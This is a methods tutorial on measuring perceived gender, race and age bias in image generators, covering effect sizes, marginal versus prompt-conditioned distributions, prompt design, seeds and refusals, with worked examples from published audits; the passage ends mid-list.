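# Measuring demographic bias in image generators with effect sizes and with marginal and conditional distributions

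## What an audit of an image generator measures

A text-to-image model, or image generator, turns a written description (the prompt) into a picture. Examples include Stable Diffusion, Midjourney, OpenAI's GPT Image and Google's Gemini image models. Most prompts that ask for a person leave many traits unspecified. "A photo of a nurse" gives an occupation but no gender, age or skin tone, yet every picture of a nurse will show all three. An audit of demographic bias studies which traits appear when the prompt doesn't specify them. The auditor generates many images, labels the people in them, and compares the mix of people across prompts. The prompt feature is the word or property being tested, such as an occupation, an adjective or a setting. The perceived trait is the gender, race, age or skin tone that a viewer or software assigns to the generated person.

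### One prompt, many images

Every generated image depends partly on chance. In a diffusion model, a very common kind of generator, a text encoder converts the prompt into a list of numbers. The model then starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by those numbers, until a clean picture remains. A number called the random seed determines the starting noise. A model running on the auditor's own machine will normally reproduce the same picture if the prompt, seed and settings stay the same, but changing the seed produces a different picture and often a different person. Other generators, including the original DALL-E, build a picture as a sequence of discrete codes and choose each code partly at random.

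A prompt produces a distribution of people, and a single image is one draw from it. One picture of a man could come from a generator that nearly always shows men or from one that shows them a third of the time. For this reason, *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) ran each prompt 400 times on each of two commercial generators, with random seeds because ordinary users leave them random. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) reused the same 20 seeds for every prompt on four versions of Stable Diffusion. Others can repeat that design exactly, but it covers only 20 starting points.

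Generated images are the product of several components, and a skew can arise in more than one of them. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points to three sources. The text encoder may already associate "doctor" with men, the main network may exaggerate patterns in its training images, and the compression that many models use to save computation may lose facial features that were rare in training. An audit of outputs measures the combined result and cannot attribute a skew to one component without further experiments.

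### Why the traits are "perceived"

*Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) bases its audit on the point that fictional people have no inherent gender or ethnicity, but pictures of them contain features that viewers read as social markers. Viewers might see a generated nurse, for example, as a woman of about thirty. The lack of an inherent identity changes what it means for a label to be accurate. A researcher who labels a photograph of a real person could in principle ask that person, but the only available check on a label for a generated face is whether other viewers see the same thing.

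Auditors differ in how they classify the people in generated images. Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, showed each image to three paid raters, accepted a label when at least two agreed, and dropped the image when all three differed. Balestri, like Gupta and Brown, used DeepFace, a face-analysis program that labels every face as a man or a woman, even when viewers would find it ambiguous. Cho, Zala and Bansal (2022), in *DALL-Eval*, recorded skin tone on a ten-step scale and declined to infer race from appearance. Luccioni and colleagues assigned no gender or ethnicity labels to their images of professions. Instead, they generated a separate set of pictures from prompts that named genders and ethnicities, grouped these into 24 clusters by visual similarity, and counted how many pictures of each profession fell into each cluster. This avoids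 forcing a label on anyone, but the clusters are harder to interpret than labels such as "men".

### A table of counts

Balestri's prompts included "a person" and "someone", each followed by the word "photorealistic". Most English speakers would treat them as interchangeable. The published percentages for GPT Image 1.5 correspond to these counts:

| Prompt | Perceived men | Perceived women | Images | Share of men |
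|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a person" | 255 | 145 | 400 | 63.75% |
| "someone" | 110 | 290 | 400 | 27.5% |
| Both prompts | 365 | 435 | 800 | 45.6% |

The bottom row gives the marginal distribution, the shares over all the images, of which 45.6% show men. Each row above it gives a conditional distribution, the shares among images from one prompt. The marginal distribution is close to balanced, although neither prompt's distribution is. It also depends on which prompts are in the audit. Adding Balestri's other two prompts ("a human being" and "an individual") raises the marginal share of men to 70.6%, because more than nine in ten of those extra images showed men.

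Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image showed the opposite pattern. Almost everyone in its pictures was a woman, but swapping the prompts made almost no difference: "a person" gave 1.0% men and "someone" gave 0.5%.

An effect size measures how large a difference or association is. The simplest one for this table is the difference in proportions, which is 63.75% minus 27.5%, or 36.25 percentage points. Other effect sizes, such as Cohen's h and Cramér's V, put such differences on standard scales.

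A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if both prompts really have the same share of men and every other assumption of the test holds, such as the images being independent draws. For the table above, it is far below one in a billion. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that a small p-value counts against the whole set of assumptions, not just equal shares. In an image audit, the doubtful assumption is often independence, since many images may share a prompt or a seed.

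A 95% confidence interval is roughly the range of effect sizes that a test would not reject at the usual cut-off of p = 0.05. For the difference between "a person" and "someone", it runs from about 30 to 43 percentage points. The 95% means that if auditors repeated the audit many times and the assumptions held, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true difference.

The p-value depends on the number of images as well as the size of the difference, so a tiny difference can be statistically significant while a much larger one is not. Gupta and Brown found that 77.0% of the people generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5 looked like men, against 81.0% for the later version SDXL. With 2,000 images from each model, the p-value was 0.002, but the difference was only four percentage points, and Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.050. The same arithmetic applies when comparing prompts.

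In a side test of OpenAI's GPT-image-1, the same researchers generated only 20 images per occupation. Men made up 80% of the programmers and 65% of the cleaners. This 15-point gap is nearly four times as wide as the one between the two Stable Diffusion models, but a standard test on the counts (16 of 20 against 13 of 20) gives a p-value of about 0.29. The confidence interval for the gap runs from −12 to 42 points. With the same percentages from 400 images per occupation, the estimated gap would still be 15 points, but the p-value would be about 0.000002 because the estimate would be far more precise.

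This matters more for image generators than for experiments with human subjects, because another thousand images cost little. Two prompts almost never produce exactly the same share of men, so an auditor who keeps generating images can make almost any difference statistically significant. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found that students, researchers and even teachers of statistics misread these quantities, often by taking statistical significance for practical importance. Reports that gave an effect estimate with its confidence interval led to fewer errors of some kinds, but error rates stayed high.

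### Bias as a measurement, fairness as a standard

We can't infer from such numbers how the generator ought to behave. Smith and colleagues found that researchers sometimes conflate bias with fairness, and proposed separating the two. They use "bias" for a measured disparity and "fairness" for a standard that the output should meet. Whoever sets that standard must justify it.

Gupta and Brown's figures for nurses show why it is useful to separate the measurement from the standard it is compared with. In images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, 35% of nurses looked like men. That is 15 points too few if the standard is equal shares, but 22 points too many if the standard is the American workforce, in which 13% of registered nurses are men.

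Some measures have a built-in standard. The score in *DALL-Eval* is the average distance of the observed shares from equal shares, and Cho and colleagues label a score of zero "unbiased". A generator that matched the American nursing workforce would score 0.37 for nurses, on a scale that ends at 0.5. Labour statistics are not a neutral standard either. Naik and Nushi, who used them as a reference, cautioned that matching them would not make a generator fair, because the real distribution of jobs is itself biased; it would only mean that the model does not make the imbalance worse. A comparison between prompts, such as the 36-point gap between "a person" and "someone", can be made without deciding what the right share would be, but judging whether the gap is objectionable still requires a standard.

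### Where the method comes from

The effect sizes come largely from psychology. The American psychologist Jacob Cohen wanted researchers to ask how large an effect was as well as whether it was significant, and his 1969 handbook on statistical power gathered the measures that are now named after him. The practice took decades to become established. *High Impact = High Statistical Standards?* notes that by its sixth edition, the publication manual of the American Psychological Association treated effect sizes and confidence intervals as a minimum expectation.

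Psychology also supplied the model for measuring bias in AI systems. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, which appeared in *Science* in 2017, adapted the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test of how readily people link two ideas. Their subject was a word embedding, which represents each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar uses have similar lists. *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* (2024) sets out the calculation, with female and male terms as the target words and art and science terms as the attributes. For each target word, the researcher takes its average similarity to the art terms and subtracts its average similarity to the science terms. The effect size is then

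(mean score of the female terms − mean score of the male terms) ÷ standard deviation of the scores of all target words,

which has the form of Cohen's d. For the p-value, the researcher re-divides the target words into two equal sets in every possible way and counts how often the result exceeds the original one. Size and significance can separate here as well, as *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) warns. Six target words allow only 20 such divisions, so even the most extreme result is a one-in-twenty event.

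Image generators became good enough to audit a few years later, and researchers began to count the people in their pictures. Cho and colleagues posted *DALL-Eval* in February 2022 and published it in 2023. They used 252 prompts, most of them combining one of 83 professions with "a man", "a woman" or "a person", and generated nine images from each. With nine images, the estimate for any one profession is rough, since the margin of error at an even split is about 33 percentage points either way. Luccioni and colleagues covered 146 professions and three systems in 2023. In the same year, Naik and Nushi generated 50 images per prompt for occupations and personality traits, and found that the one-word prompt "person" produced 70% men on DALL-E 2 and 66% women on Stable Diffusion.

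Newer systems have replaced those generators and the percentages are out of date, but audits still use the same designs on a larger scale. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) covers 27 systems and 51,300 images. Its main prompts combine 14 demographic terms with two sexes and eight occupations, and further prompts leave out one of the terms to show what each system does by default.

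### The steps of an audit

1. State the question: which prompt feature, which perceived trait, which generator, and what the results will be compared with.
2. Write the prompts and give each one a weight. Together these form the prompt distribution, over which the auditor averages to get the marginal shares.
3. Decide how many images each prompt needs, then generate them, keeping a record of the model version, the settings and any fixed seeds.
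4. Label the perceived traits, and check a sample of the labels against human viewers.
5. Count the labels for each prompt and work out the marginal and conditional shares.
6. Compute an effect size that suits the trait, with a confidence interval.
7. Check whether some other feature of the prompts, one that tends to occur with the feature under test, could account for the difference.
8. Allow for the number of comparisons, since a long list of features will yield some large differences by luck.
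9. Judge the effect against a stated benchmark, and report the results that showed little along with the striking ones.

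## Choosing between the marginal and the prompt-conditioned distribution

An audit with many prompts yields a conditional distribution for each prompt and one marginal distribution across all of them. Most claims about stereotyping concern particular prompts, which the marginal distribution does not describe individually. Auditors often report the marginal share first because it is a single number and makes generators easy to rank.

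### The marginal as a weighted average

Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, define both distributions formally as part of Concept2Concept, their framework for auditing image generators. The auditor begins with a prompt distribution p(t), which gives every prompt t a probability, then draws N prompts from it and generates K images from each. An object detector, software that finds and names the things in a picture, lists the concepts in every image, such as "woman", "man" or "jacket". The conditional distribution p(C|t) describes how often the concepts appear in images from prompt t. The marginal distribution p(C) is the average of the conditional distributions, with each prompt counted according to its probability:

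p(C) = ∫ p(C|t) p(t) dt

Most audits use a finite list of prompts, so the integral becomes a sum. If prompt i has weight wᵢ and the weights add up to 1, then

marginal share of men = w₁ × (share of men for prompt 1) + w₂ × (share of men for prompt 2) + …

When every prompt has the same number of images, a count over all the images gives each of the N prompts a weight of 1/N. When the numbers differ, prompts with more images get more weight, whether or not the auditor intended it. Either way, the marginal share lies between the lowest and highest conditional shares, and very different sets of conditional shares can produce the same marginal share.

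Abdel Magid and colleagues illustrated this with nine equally weighted prompts of the form "A photo of a [age] person [action]". The ages were young, middle-aged and old, and the actions were jogging, sprinting and running. In roughly 3,000 images, the detector found a woman in about 60% of the jogging pictures and a man in about 80% of the running pictures, although the two verbs mean nearly the same thing. The generator is an old one by now. (The settings for the experiment name SDXL-Lightning, a fast variant of Stable Diffusion XL, while the main text gives Stable Diffusion 2.1.)

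Suppose for simplicity that every picture shows one person, so that women appear in about 20% of the running images and 60% of the jogging images. Equal numbers of jogging and running prompts would give a marginal share of 40% women, which doesn't match the share for either verb. Three jogging prompts for every running prompt would give 50%, and a reader who saw only that figure would think the generator was balanced.

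### The auditor's choice of prompts

Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, tested 13 commercial generators on the same 75 prompts, with one image per prompt from each generator. Each prompt described a person at work. Twenty-five of the professions were stereotypically male, 25 were stereotypically female and 25 were neither. An automated judge decided whether each picture showed a man, and agreed with a human rater on 135 of 140 sampled images. The published results correspond to these counts:

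| Professions in the prompts | Men | Not men | Images | Share of men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 294 | 22 | 316 | 93.0% |
| Neither | 222 | 103 | 325 | 68.3% |
| Stereotypically female | 73 | 251 | 324 | 22.5% |
| All | 589 | 376 | 965 | 61.0% |

The 61.0% in the bottom row depends on the decision to write 25 prompts of each kind. Keeping the three conditional shares and changing only the weights gives quite different totals:

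| Weight on male / neutral / female professions | Marginal share of men |
|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 61.3% |
| 60% / 20% / 20% | 74.0% |
| 20% / 20% / 60% | 45.8% |

Nothing about the generators differs between these rows. An auditor could get any figure from 22.5% to 93.0% by choosing suitable weights.

Contreras tested the 61.0% against an even split, found a p-value below 10⁻¹¹, and took this as a sign of systemic bias towards men. The p-value addresses chance variation in the images for this mix of prompts, so generating more images would not make the result less dependent on the mix. The 68.3% for neutral professions is better evidence for the same conclusion, because men hold on average about half of those jobs in the United States (49.8%), and the 68.3% does not depend on how much weight the group gets in the mix. It could still change with a different selection of neutral professions,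 since it is an average over 25 prompts and 13 generators.

Refusals can also change the weights unintentionally. Amazon's Titan Image Generator v2 refused nine of the prompts for stereotypically male professions, mostly ones about authority figures, so that group had 16 images instead of 25. The model's overall share of men was 48.5%, but it would have been 51.7%, a majority, if the three groups had been weighted equally.

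Images without a visible person cause the same problem. When Abdel Magid and colleagues tried to reproduce an earlier audit, Try Before You Bias, they found women in 19.6% of the images, compared with the 31.6% originally reported. They had used only the profession prompts from a larger set, and many of their images contained no detectable person, which they thought probably explained the discrepancy. Auditors who drop refusals and images without a visible person should at least report how many they dropped for each prompt.

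The marginal is the right quantity when the prompt distribution represents something real. For example, to estimate what the users of a service see on average, an auditor would weight each prompt by how often users send it. Abdel Magid and colleagues recommend real prompts for auditing datasets, and sampled from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of user prompts and the images that users preferred. Developers use it to train and evaluate generators. The team found child sexual abuse material and sexualised pictures of women, including from prompts that had not asked for sexual content, and the creators took the dataset offline. The overall frequencies in Pick-a-Pic described a real set of images that other models might learn from.

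A handwritten list of occupations usually doesn't represent a real population. Giving surgeons and florists equal weight, for example, matches neither how often users request them nor how many people hold each job. For such a list, the conditional shares are the main result, and any marginal share needs to be reported with its weights.

### Similar marginals, different generators

Two of the generators in the 13-model audit had almost the same marginal share of men:

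| Generator | Male professions | Neutral | Female professions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway Gen-4 | 96.0% | 40.0% | 4.0% | 46.7% |
| Amazon Nova Canvas | 64.0% | 44.0% | 37.5% | 48.6% |

Gen-4 and Nova Canvas would rank next to each other by the marginal, but the share of men differed between the male and female professions by 92 percentage points in Gen-4's images and by 26.5 in Nova Canvas's. Gen-4 had the lowest overall share of men of the 13 generators and, by Contreras's measure, also exaggerated the labour market's gender imbalance the most.

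The result for Nova Canvas is uncertain because the samples are small. Contreras found no significant difference between its male and female professions, but with about 25 images in each group, a 95% confidence interval for the 26.5-point gap runs from roughly zero to 54 points. Nova Canvas may well stereotype strongly. The contrast with Gen-4 is much too large for sampling error of this size to explain.

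Because the audit has only one image per prompt, it also supports estimates for groups of professions but not for any single profession on any one generator. For example, Nova Canvas produced a man for 16 of the 25 stereotypically male professions. It might draw men about 64% of the time for every one of them, or it might always draw men for 16 professions and never for the other nine. One image per profession cannot distinguish these cases. Combining the generators gives up to 13 images per prompt, but the result describes a mixture of 13 systems.

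Gupta and Brown had far more images per occupation in their comparison of four Stable Diffusion versions. They chose ten historically male and ten historically female occupations, wrote five phrasings for each, and generated 20 images per phrasing, which makes 100 for each occupation on each version. Their marginal and conditional results moved differently over time:

| Version | Marginal share of men | Average distance of an occupation from 50% |
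|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 28.9 points |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 31.5 points |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 32.5 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 29.1 points |

Between the first version and the last, the marginal share moved almost seven percentage points closer to an even split, but the average occupation came no closer.

This happens because occupations on opposite sides of 50% cancel out in the marginal but not in the average distance. If men were the majority in every occupation, the average distance would be men's marginal share minus 50, which is 27.0 points for version 1.5 and 20.1 for version 3 Medium. The actual distances are 1.9 and 9.0 points larger because of the occupations where women are the majority. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew mostly women for seven of the ten historically female occupations, while the earlier versions did so for only two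 to four.

The change from SDXL is even sharper. The share of men in historically female occupations fell from 65.5% to 45.2%. Each group supplied half of the images, so the marginal shares imply that the share of men in historically male occupations fell only from about 96.5% to 95.0%. The gap between the two groups grew from 31 to 50 points even though the marginal moved towards parity.

Progress since version 1.5 is small if the goal is equal shares in each occupation. It is larger if the goal is to resemble the American workforce, because version 3 Medium underrepresented women by 20.4 points on average, the smallest shortfall of the four. Auditors have to choose a reference distribution and, separately, decide whether to use marginal or conditional shares.

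### "A person" is one more prompt

It is tempting to treat the output for "a person" as the generator's overall default, and so as a substitute for the marginal. But leaving the occupation out of a prompt does not make the generator average over occupations. The words "a person" condition the picture just as "a nurse" does. Among Balestri's four neutral prompts, the share of men varied enormously on one of the two generators:

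| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |
| All four | 70.6% | 6.3% |

An auditor may still use a neutral prompt as a baseline, as long as the report says which one, because the choice can decide the result. If GPT Image 1.5 drew 80% men for an occupation, that share would be 19 points below its share for "a human being", 16 points above its share for "a person" and more than 52 points above its share for "someone".

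Contreras inferred from the neutral professions that the default "person" in many models is male, and GPT Image 1 did draw men for 88% of those professions. But its successor, GPT Image 1.5, draws mostly women for "someone", and Gemini draws mostly women for all four neutral prompts. Results for neutral professions may therefore not carry over to prompts that mention no work.

The choice of generator matters as much as the prompt. Balestri also reports that 38.5% of all 3,200 images showed men, but this figure averages one generator at 70.6% with another at 6.3%, so it doesn't describe the output of either. Averaging distorts the results for perceived race much less. The software classified 95.9% of the people in Gemini's images and 96.9% of those in GPT's as white, and the pattern was stable across the prompts, so the combined figure of 96.4% is a fair summary of both generators.

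### Comparing a feature with the average

Auditors often say that a prompt feature raises or lowers a demographic group's share of images "compared with the average". The average includes the images with that feature, so those images are partly compared with themselves. The gap is therefore smaller than it would be in a comparison with only the images that lack the feature, and the difference is easy to calculate.

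Let w be the feature's weight in the prompt distribution, a the share of men among images with the feature, b the share among all the other images, and m the marginal share. Then

m = wa + (1 − w)b

and subtracting both sides from a gives

a − m = (1 − w)(a − b).

The gap between a prompt and the marginal is therefore (1 − w) times the gap between that prompt and all other prompts. For "someone" on GPT Image 1.5, the weight w is one quarter. The prompt produced 27.5% men (a) and the marginal is 70.6% men (m), so the gap to the marginal is −43.1 points. The other three prompts together produced 85.0% men, so the gap to them is −57.5 points, and three quarters of −57.5 is −43.1.

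With a long list of equally weighted occupations, comparing one occupation with the marginal gives nearly the same gap as comparing it with the other occupations. Each occupation supplied one twentieth of Gupta and Brown's images for a given version, so its gap to the marginal is 95% of its gap to the other 19. The gap shrinks much more for a feature with a large weight. If 80% of the prompts contain the word "professional", a 40-point gap between prompts with and without it shrinks to eight points when the auditor compares the prompts containing it with the marginal.

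Measuring gaps against the marginal can reverse the ranking of features that appear in different shares of the prompts. Suppose one feature appears in 60% of the prompts and has a gap of 40 points to the prompts without it, while another appears in 5% and has a gap of 20 points. Their gaps to the marginal are 16 and 19 points, so the weaker feature ranks higher.

It is better to compare images that have the feature with images that don't, partly because the usual tests for two proportions assume separate groups, and the whole audit includes the images with the feature. This comparison still depends on which other prompts are in the audit, because they determine b, and it cannot separate the effect of the feature from the effects of others that tend to occur with it.

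### The direction of conditioning

The share of men among images of male professions is not the share of male professions among images of men. In the 13-model audit, 294 of the 316 images of stereotypically male professions showed men, which is 93.0%. Of the 589 images that showed men, the same 294 came from those professions, which is 49.9%. In symbols, the first is P(trait given feature) and the second is P(feature given trait). Bayes' rule connects them:

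P(feature given trait) = P(trait given feature) × w ÷ P(trait),

where w is again the feature's weight and P(trait) is the marginal share.

For an audit of a generator, P(trait given feature) is usually the more useful direction, because the generator produces a person in response to the user's prompt. The reverse, P(feature given trait), depends on how many prompts of each kind the auditor wrote. If stereotypically male professions made up 60% of the prompts and the other two groups 20% each, 75% of the men would come from male professions. If stereotypically female professions made up 60% instead, that figure would be 41%. The 93.0% would be the same in both cases, as long as the professions within each group kept their relative weights.

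The two distributions are easy to confuse when an auditor starts from finished images, selects, for example, the images of women and counts the settings in which they appear. This gives each setting's share of those images. If most of the prompts described hospitals, most of the women would be in hospitals even if the generator drew just as many men there.

Some common measures of association have no direction. Abdel Magid and colleagues suggest several measures from association mining for finding concepts that go together. The "confidence" of a rule is a conditional share, so it has an explicit direction. "Lift" is the share of images with both properties divided by the share expected if the two were unrelated, and swapping the properties doesn't change it. For men and stereotypically male professions, lift is 93.0 ÷ 61.0, or 1.52, so the two occur together about one and a half times as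 often as they would by chance.

Lift also changes with the weights because its denominator is the marginal share. The 60/20/20 mix, which puts most weight on the male professions, lowers lift to 1.26, and the reverse mix raises it to 2.03. A difference in lift between two studies may therefore reflect only a difference in their prompt lists.

### Summarising many conditional distributions

An audit with hundreds of prompts needs a summary that keeps some information about the individual prompts. The average distance from 50% is one such summary. Contreras's fairness score averages this distance across the three groups of professions and rescales it so that 1 means an even split in every group. Nova Canvas scores 0.78 and Gen-4 scores 0.32, though their marginals are only two points apart.

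Abdel Magid and colleagues use the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the conditional shares divided by the marginal share. It is low when a concept appears about equally often for every prompt and high when certain prompts trigger it. This measure works poorly for a trait with two categories because the result depends on which category the auditor counts. Across Balestri's four prompts, the standard deviation for GPT Image 1.5 is 28 points, and the coefficient of variation is 0.40 for men and 0.96 for women. For Gemini, the standard deviation is under six points, but the coefficient for men is 0.90 because so few of the people it generates are men. An auditor who looked only at men would conclude that Gemini was more sensitive to wording than GPT Image 1.5. Using the standard deviation alone avoids this problem, but random variation between small batches of images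 inflates it. With 20 images per prompt, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 11 points when the true share is 50% for every prompt.

Google's technical report *Imagen 3* (2024) included a simpler measure, the percentage of prompts with homogeneous outputs. A prompt's outputs are homogeneous if all its images fall into one category, for example if everyone looks masculine. Google explained that, without this measure, a test set with equal numbers of feminine-leaning and masculine-leaning prompts could reward a biased model. A generator that drew every nurse as a woman and every doctor as a man could score a perfect 50% on the marginal distribution but would get the worst possible homogeneity score.

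| Measure | Imagen 2 | Imagen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived masculine, all images | 67.3% | 62.5% |
| Prompts homogeneous for gender | 50.0% | 15.5% |
| Perceived age 30 or under, all images | 55.6% | 58.2% |
| Prompts homogeneous for age | 36.2% | 25.9% |

For gender, the marginal share changed by less than five points, while the share of homogeneous prompts fell by more than two thirds. For age, the marginal distribution moved slightly further from an even split, even though fewer prompts were homogeneous. The same report describes a test with 100 images for each of 140 professions, enough for a rough distribution for each one, but Google published only the totals, in which the share of feminine-looking people rose from 30% to 36%.

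Homogeneity has a serious weakness: it depends on how many images each prompt gets. If a prompt gives men with probability p, and the n images are independent draws, the chance that they all show the same gender is

pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a prompt produces 90% men, the chance that every image shows a man is 66% with four images, 12% with 20, and almost zero with 100. An auditor could therefore make a generator look more varied by generating more images. Homogeneity figures are comparable only if they use the same number of images per prompt, and Google did not report that number for its measure.

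OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports how many prompts produced more than one demographic category in 20 attempts. GPT-4o produced both men and women for 46% of prompts about individuals, such as "a doctor", and the same gender all 20 times for the other 54%. The older DALL·E 3 produced both for 35%. The measure counts one exception in 20 the same as an even split. For perceived race, 85% of GPT-4o's prompts produced more than one category, although 67% of all the individuals were classified as white.

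To capture the balance as well, OpenAI reported Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads over its categories. For two categories with shares p and 1 − p, it is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

which is 0 when everyone falls into one category and 1 for an even split. The individuals were 79% male and 21% female, and the entropy of that split is 0.74. OpenAI's figure is 0.27. The most likely explanation is that it averages the entropies of the separate prompts, many of which gave only men or only women.

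If that is right, and every prompt has equal weight, the difference of 0.47 is the mutual information between prompt and gender, which measures how much knowing the prompt reduces uncertainty about the gender of the person shown. For prompts that asked for groups of people, the split was 56% to 44%, with an entropy of 0.99, and the reported figure was 0.95. The prompt made little difference there because almost every prompt produced a good mixture of genders.

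Variation is desirable only when the prompt leaves the trait open. OpenAI ran a separate test with prompts such as "The founding fathers", for which it expected no variation, and found that 97% of the outputs matched its expectations. An auditor who included such prompts in a homogeneity score would penalise a generator for historical accuracy.

Neither company has published comparable figures in the documentation for its more recent generators. OpenAI's *System Card* for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) measure how often the systems block pictures that violate company policy, but include no demographic shares, entropies or homogeneity scores. Google DeepMind's model cards for *Gemini 3 Pro Image* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) compare picture quality and list safety policies, but do not report the demographics of the people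 pictured. Anyone who wants either distribution for these generators has to find an outside audit or generate the images.

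## Writing the prompts and deciding how many images to generate

An auditor first has to choose prompts for the generator. The auditor can write them, collect them from real users, or have a program search for them.

### Controlled prompts, user prompts and searched prompts

Controlled prompts differ in only one feature. In *Strike a POSE* (2026), a study of how generators portray men and women, each pair of prompts describes a man and a woman in the same occupation. Both images start from the same seed, so any difference between them must come from the gender word. An auditor can also change only the occupation, such as from "nurse" to "doctor", and count the men and women generated for each.

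*IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses sets of three prompts. In one set, the neutral prompt is "A person sprinting on a track field", and the other two replace "person" with "Black person" and "White person". The neutral prompt shows the generator's default, and the other two show whether it follows a request that agrees with a stereotype as reliably as one that contradicts it. On Qwen-Image, an open model from Alibaba, requests that agreed with the stereotype succeeded in 72.0% of images, and requests that contradicted it in 48.1%. A difference in how hard the attributes are to draw seems unlikely to explain the gap, because both kinds of request succeeded about 38% of the time in scenes where no neutral image showed the stereotype.

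A controlled comparison can't establish how often users run into the effect. Dai and colleagues kept 1,831 of 4,705 candidate scenes, choosing those where Qwen-Image's neutral images leaned towards the stereotype. Their finding that 52% of neutral images showed the stereotype therefore applies to scenes selected for that tendency. Before the selection, about a third of the scenes leaned that way.

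Prompts from real users can answer the question about frequency. DiffusionDB is a public collection of 14 million images that Stable Diffusion generated from 1.8 million different prompts by Discord users. A sample from it shows what those users received, but their prompts differ in many ways at once. *Descriptions of women are longer than that of men* (2024) analysed all 1.8 million prompts and reports one such difference in its title. Comparing user prompts about women with those about men therefore also compares longer prompts with shorter ones.

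*Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) describes a program that searches for readable prompts that produce skewed results. In a test with several people per picture, men made up 61% of the faces when a language model wrote the prompts without the search, and 78% when the program searched for prompts that produce more men. The test shows that such prompts exist, but not how common they are.

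An auditor can sample real prompts and change one word in each. This isolates the effect of that word while keeping the rest of the prompt realistic.

### Templates and paraphrases

Most audits put the feature into a fixed template such as "a photo of a [profession]", but results from one template may not carry over to another. Gupta and Brown found that the share of men for an occupation varied across five templates, with an average standard deviation of 9.6 to 13.3 percentage points depending on the model. Some of that is chance variation between batches of 20 images.

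Dai and colleagues tested whether a bare template predicts how a generator draws the same subject in a scene. For 246 subjects, they measured how far the images leaned towards the stereotype in the original scene and in "a photo of" the subject. The mean squared difference was 0.198, compared with 0.095 when they shuffled the scene and template labels. Many of the original scenes contained a cue for one side, which could explain part of the difference. But for the 86 subjects whose scene had no cue, it was still 0.167, compared with 0.097 after shuffling, so an audit that uses only bare templates may not show how the generator draws the same subjects in scenes.

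*ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026) varied the setting, using 18 prompts for each of 92 occupations. Some prompts gave only the occupation, some added a related place and activity, and others added an unrelated one, such as a park or a supermarket. The related and unrelated prompts have the same structure, so comparing them isolates the effect of the setting fitting the job. Comparing the occupation-only prompts with the unrelated ones mixes the effect of adding a setting with the effect of that setting not fitting the job. Factorial designs, which combine every level of one feature with every level of another, extend this approach to several features.

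Each template should appear with every feature under test. If "nurse" appears only in "a photo of a nurse" and "doctor" only in "a portrait of a doctor at work", any difference between the two sets of images could come from the occupation or from the rest of the wording.

### Fixed and fresh seeds

Reusing the same seeds for two prompts can make a comparison more precise. Suppose an auditor runs two prompts on the same 100 seeds, and the first produces 60 men and the second 45. Both prompts produce a man on 40 seeds, so 20 seeds switch from a man to a woman and five switch the other way. The standard error of the 15-point gap, which is the typical size of its chance error, is 4.8 points. It would be 7.0 points with separate seeds for each prompt. The gain depends on how strongly the seed influences gender across prompts, and there is no gain if the seed has no influence.

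Images generated from the same seeds aren't independent, so comparing them requires a paired test. McNemar's test, for example, uses only the 25 seeds whose label switched. Many commercial services don't let users set a seed, so each of their images is an independent draw.

An auditor who selects prompts because of their results needs to check them on new seeds. Dai and colleagues generated new images for 299 of the scenes they had kept. On the original seeds, 86.6% of these scenes had leaned towards the stereotype on average, but only 61.2% did on three new seeds, because some of the selected scenes had leaned that way by chance.

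They also measured how reliable a single image is. A scene's lean on one seed correlated at 0.62 with its lean on another. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over k seeds as

k × 0.62 ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × 0.62),

which is 0.83 for three seeds and 0.91 for six. This is enough to rank scenes against one another fairly well, but three images say very little about the share of men for any one prompt.

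### Refusals

Refusals change the weights of the prompts and can also make a generator look less biased than it is. When Dai and colleagues sent their neutral prompts to Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, it returned no image for 21.2% of requests, mostly for prompts about race, religion and professions. It failed on all three attempts for 245 scenes. Its average stereotype score was 3.16 on a scale from 0 to 5, the lowest of the four generators they tested.

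The refused images could change that ranking. In the extreme cases, the average would have been 2.49 if they had all scored 0 and 3.55 if they had all scored 5. The second figure is higher than the 3.49 of GPT Image 2, the generator with the highest score.

An auditor can limit the comparison to prompts that every generator answered. This makes it fair for those prompts but excludes the ones that a developer's filters treat as sensitive. It also helps to decide in advance how many times to retry a failed request.

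### What the generator receives

Many current systems process the prompt with a language model before generating an image, and in some of them the language model expands it into a longer prompt. An auditor might compare "a nurse" with "a doctor" while the image generator receives one paragraph that already mentions a woman and another that already mentions a man. The audit would still measure what users get, but the skew would have come from the rewriting.

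Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, studied this stage. They wrote 1,024 prompts at four levels of detail:

- an occupation alone, such as "A botanist"
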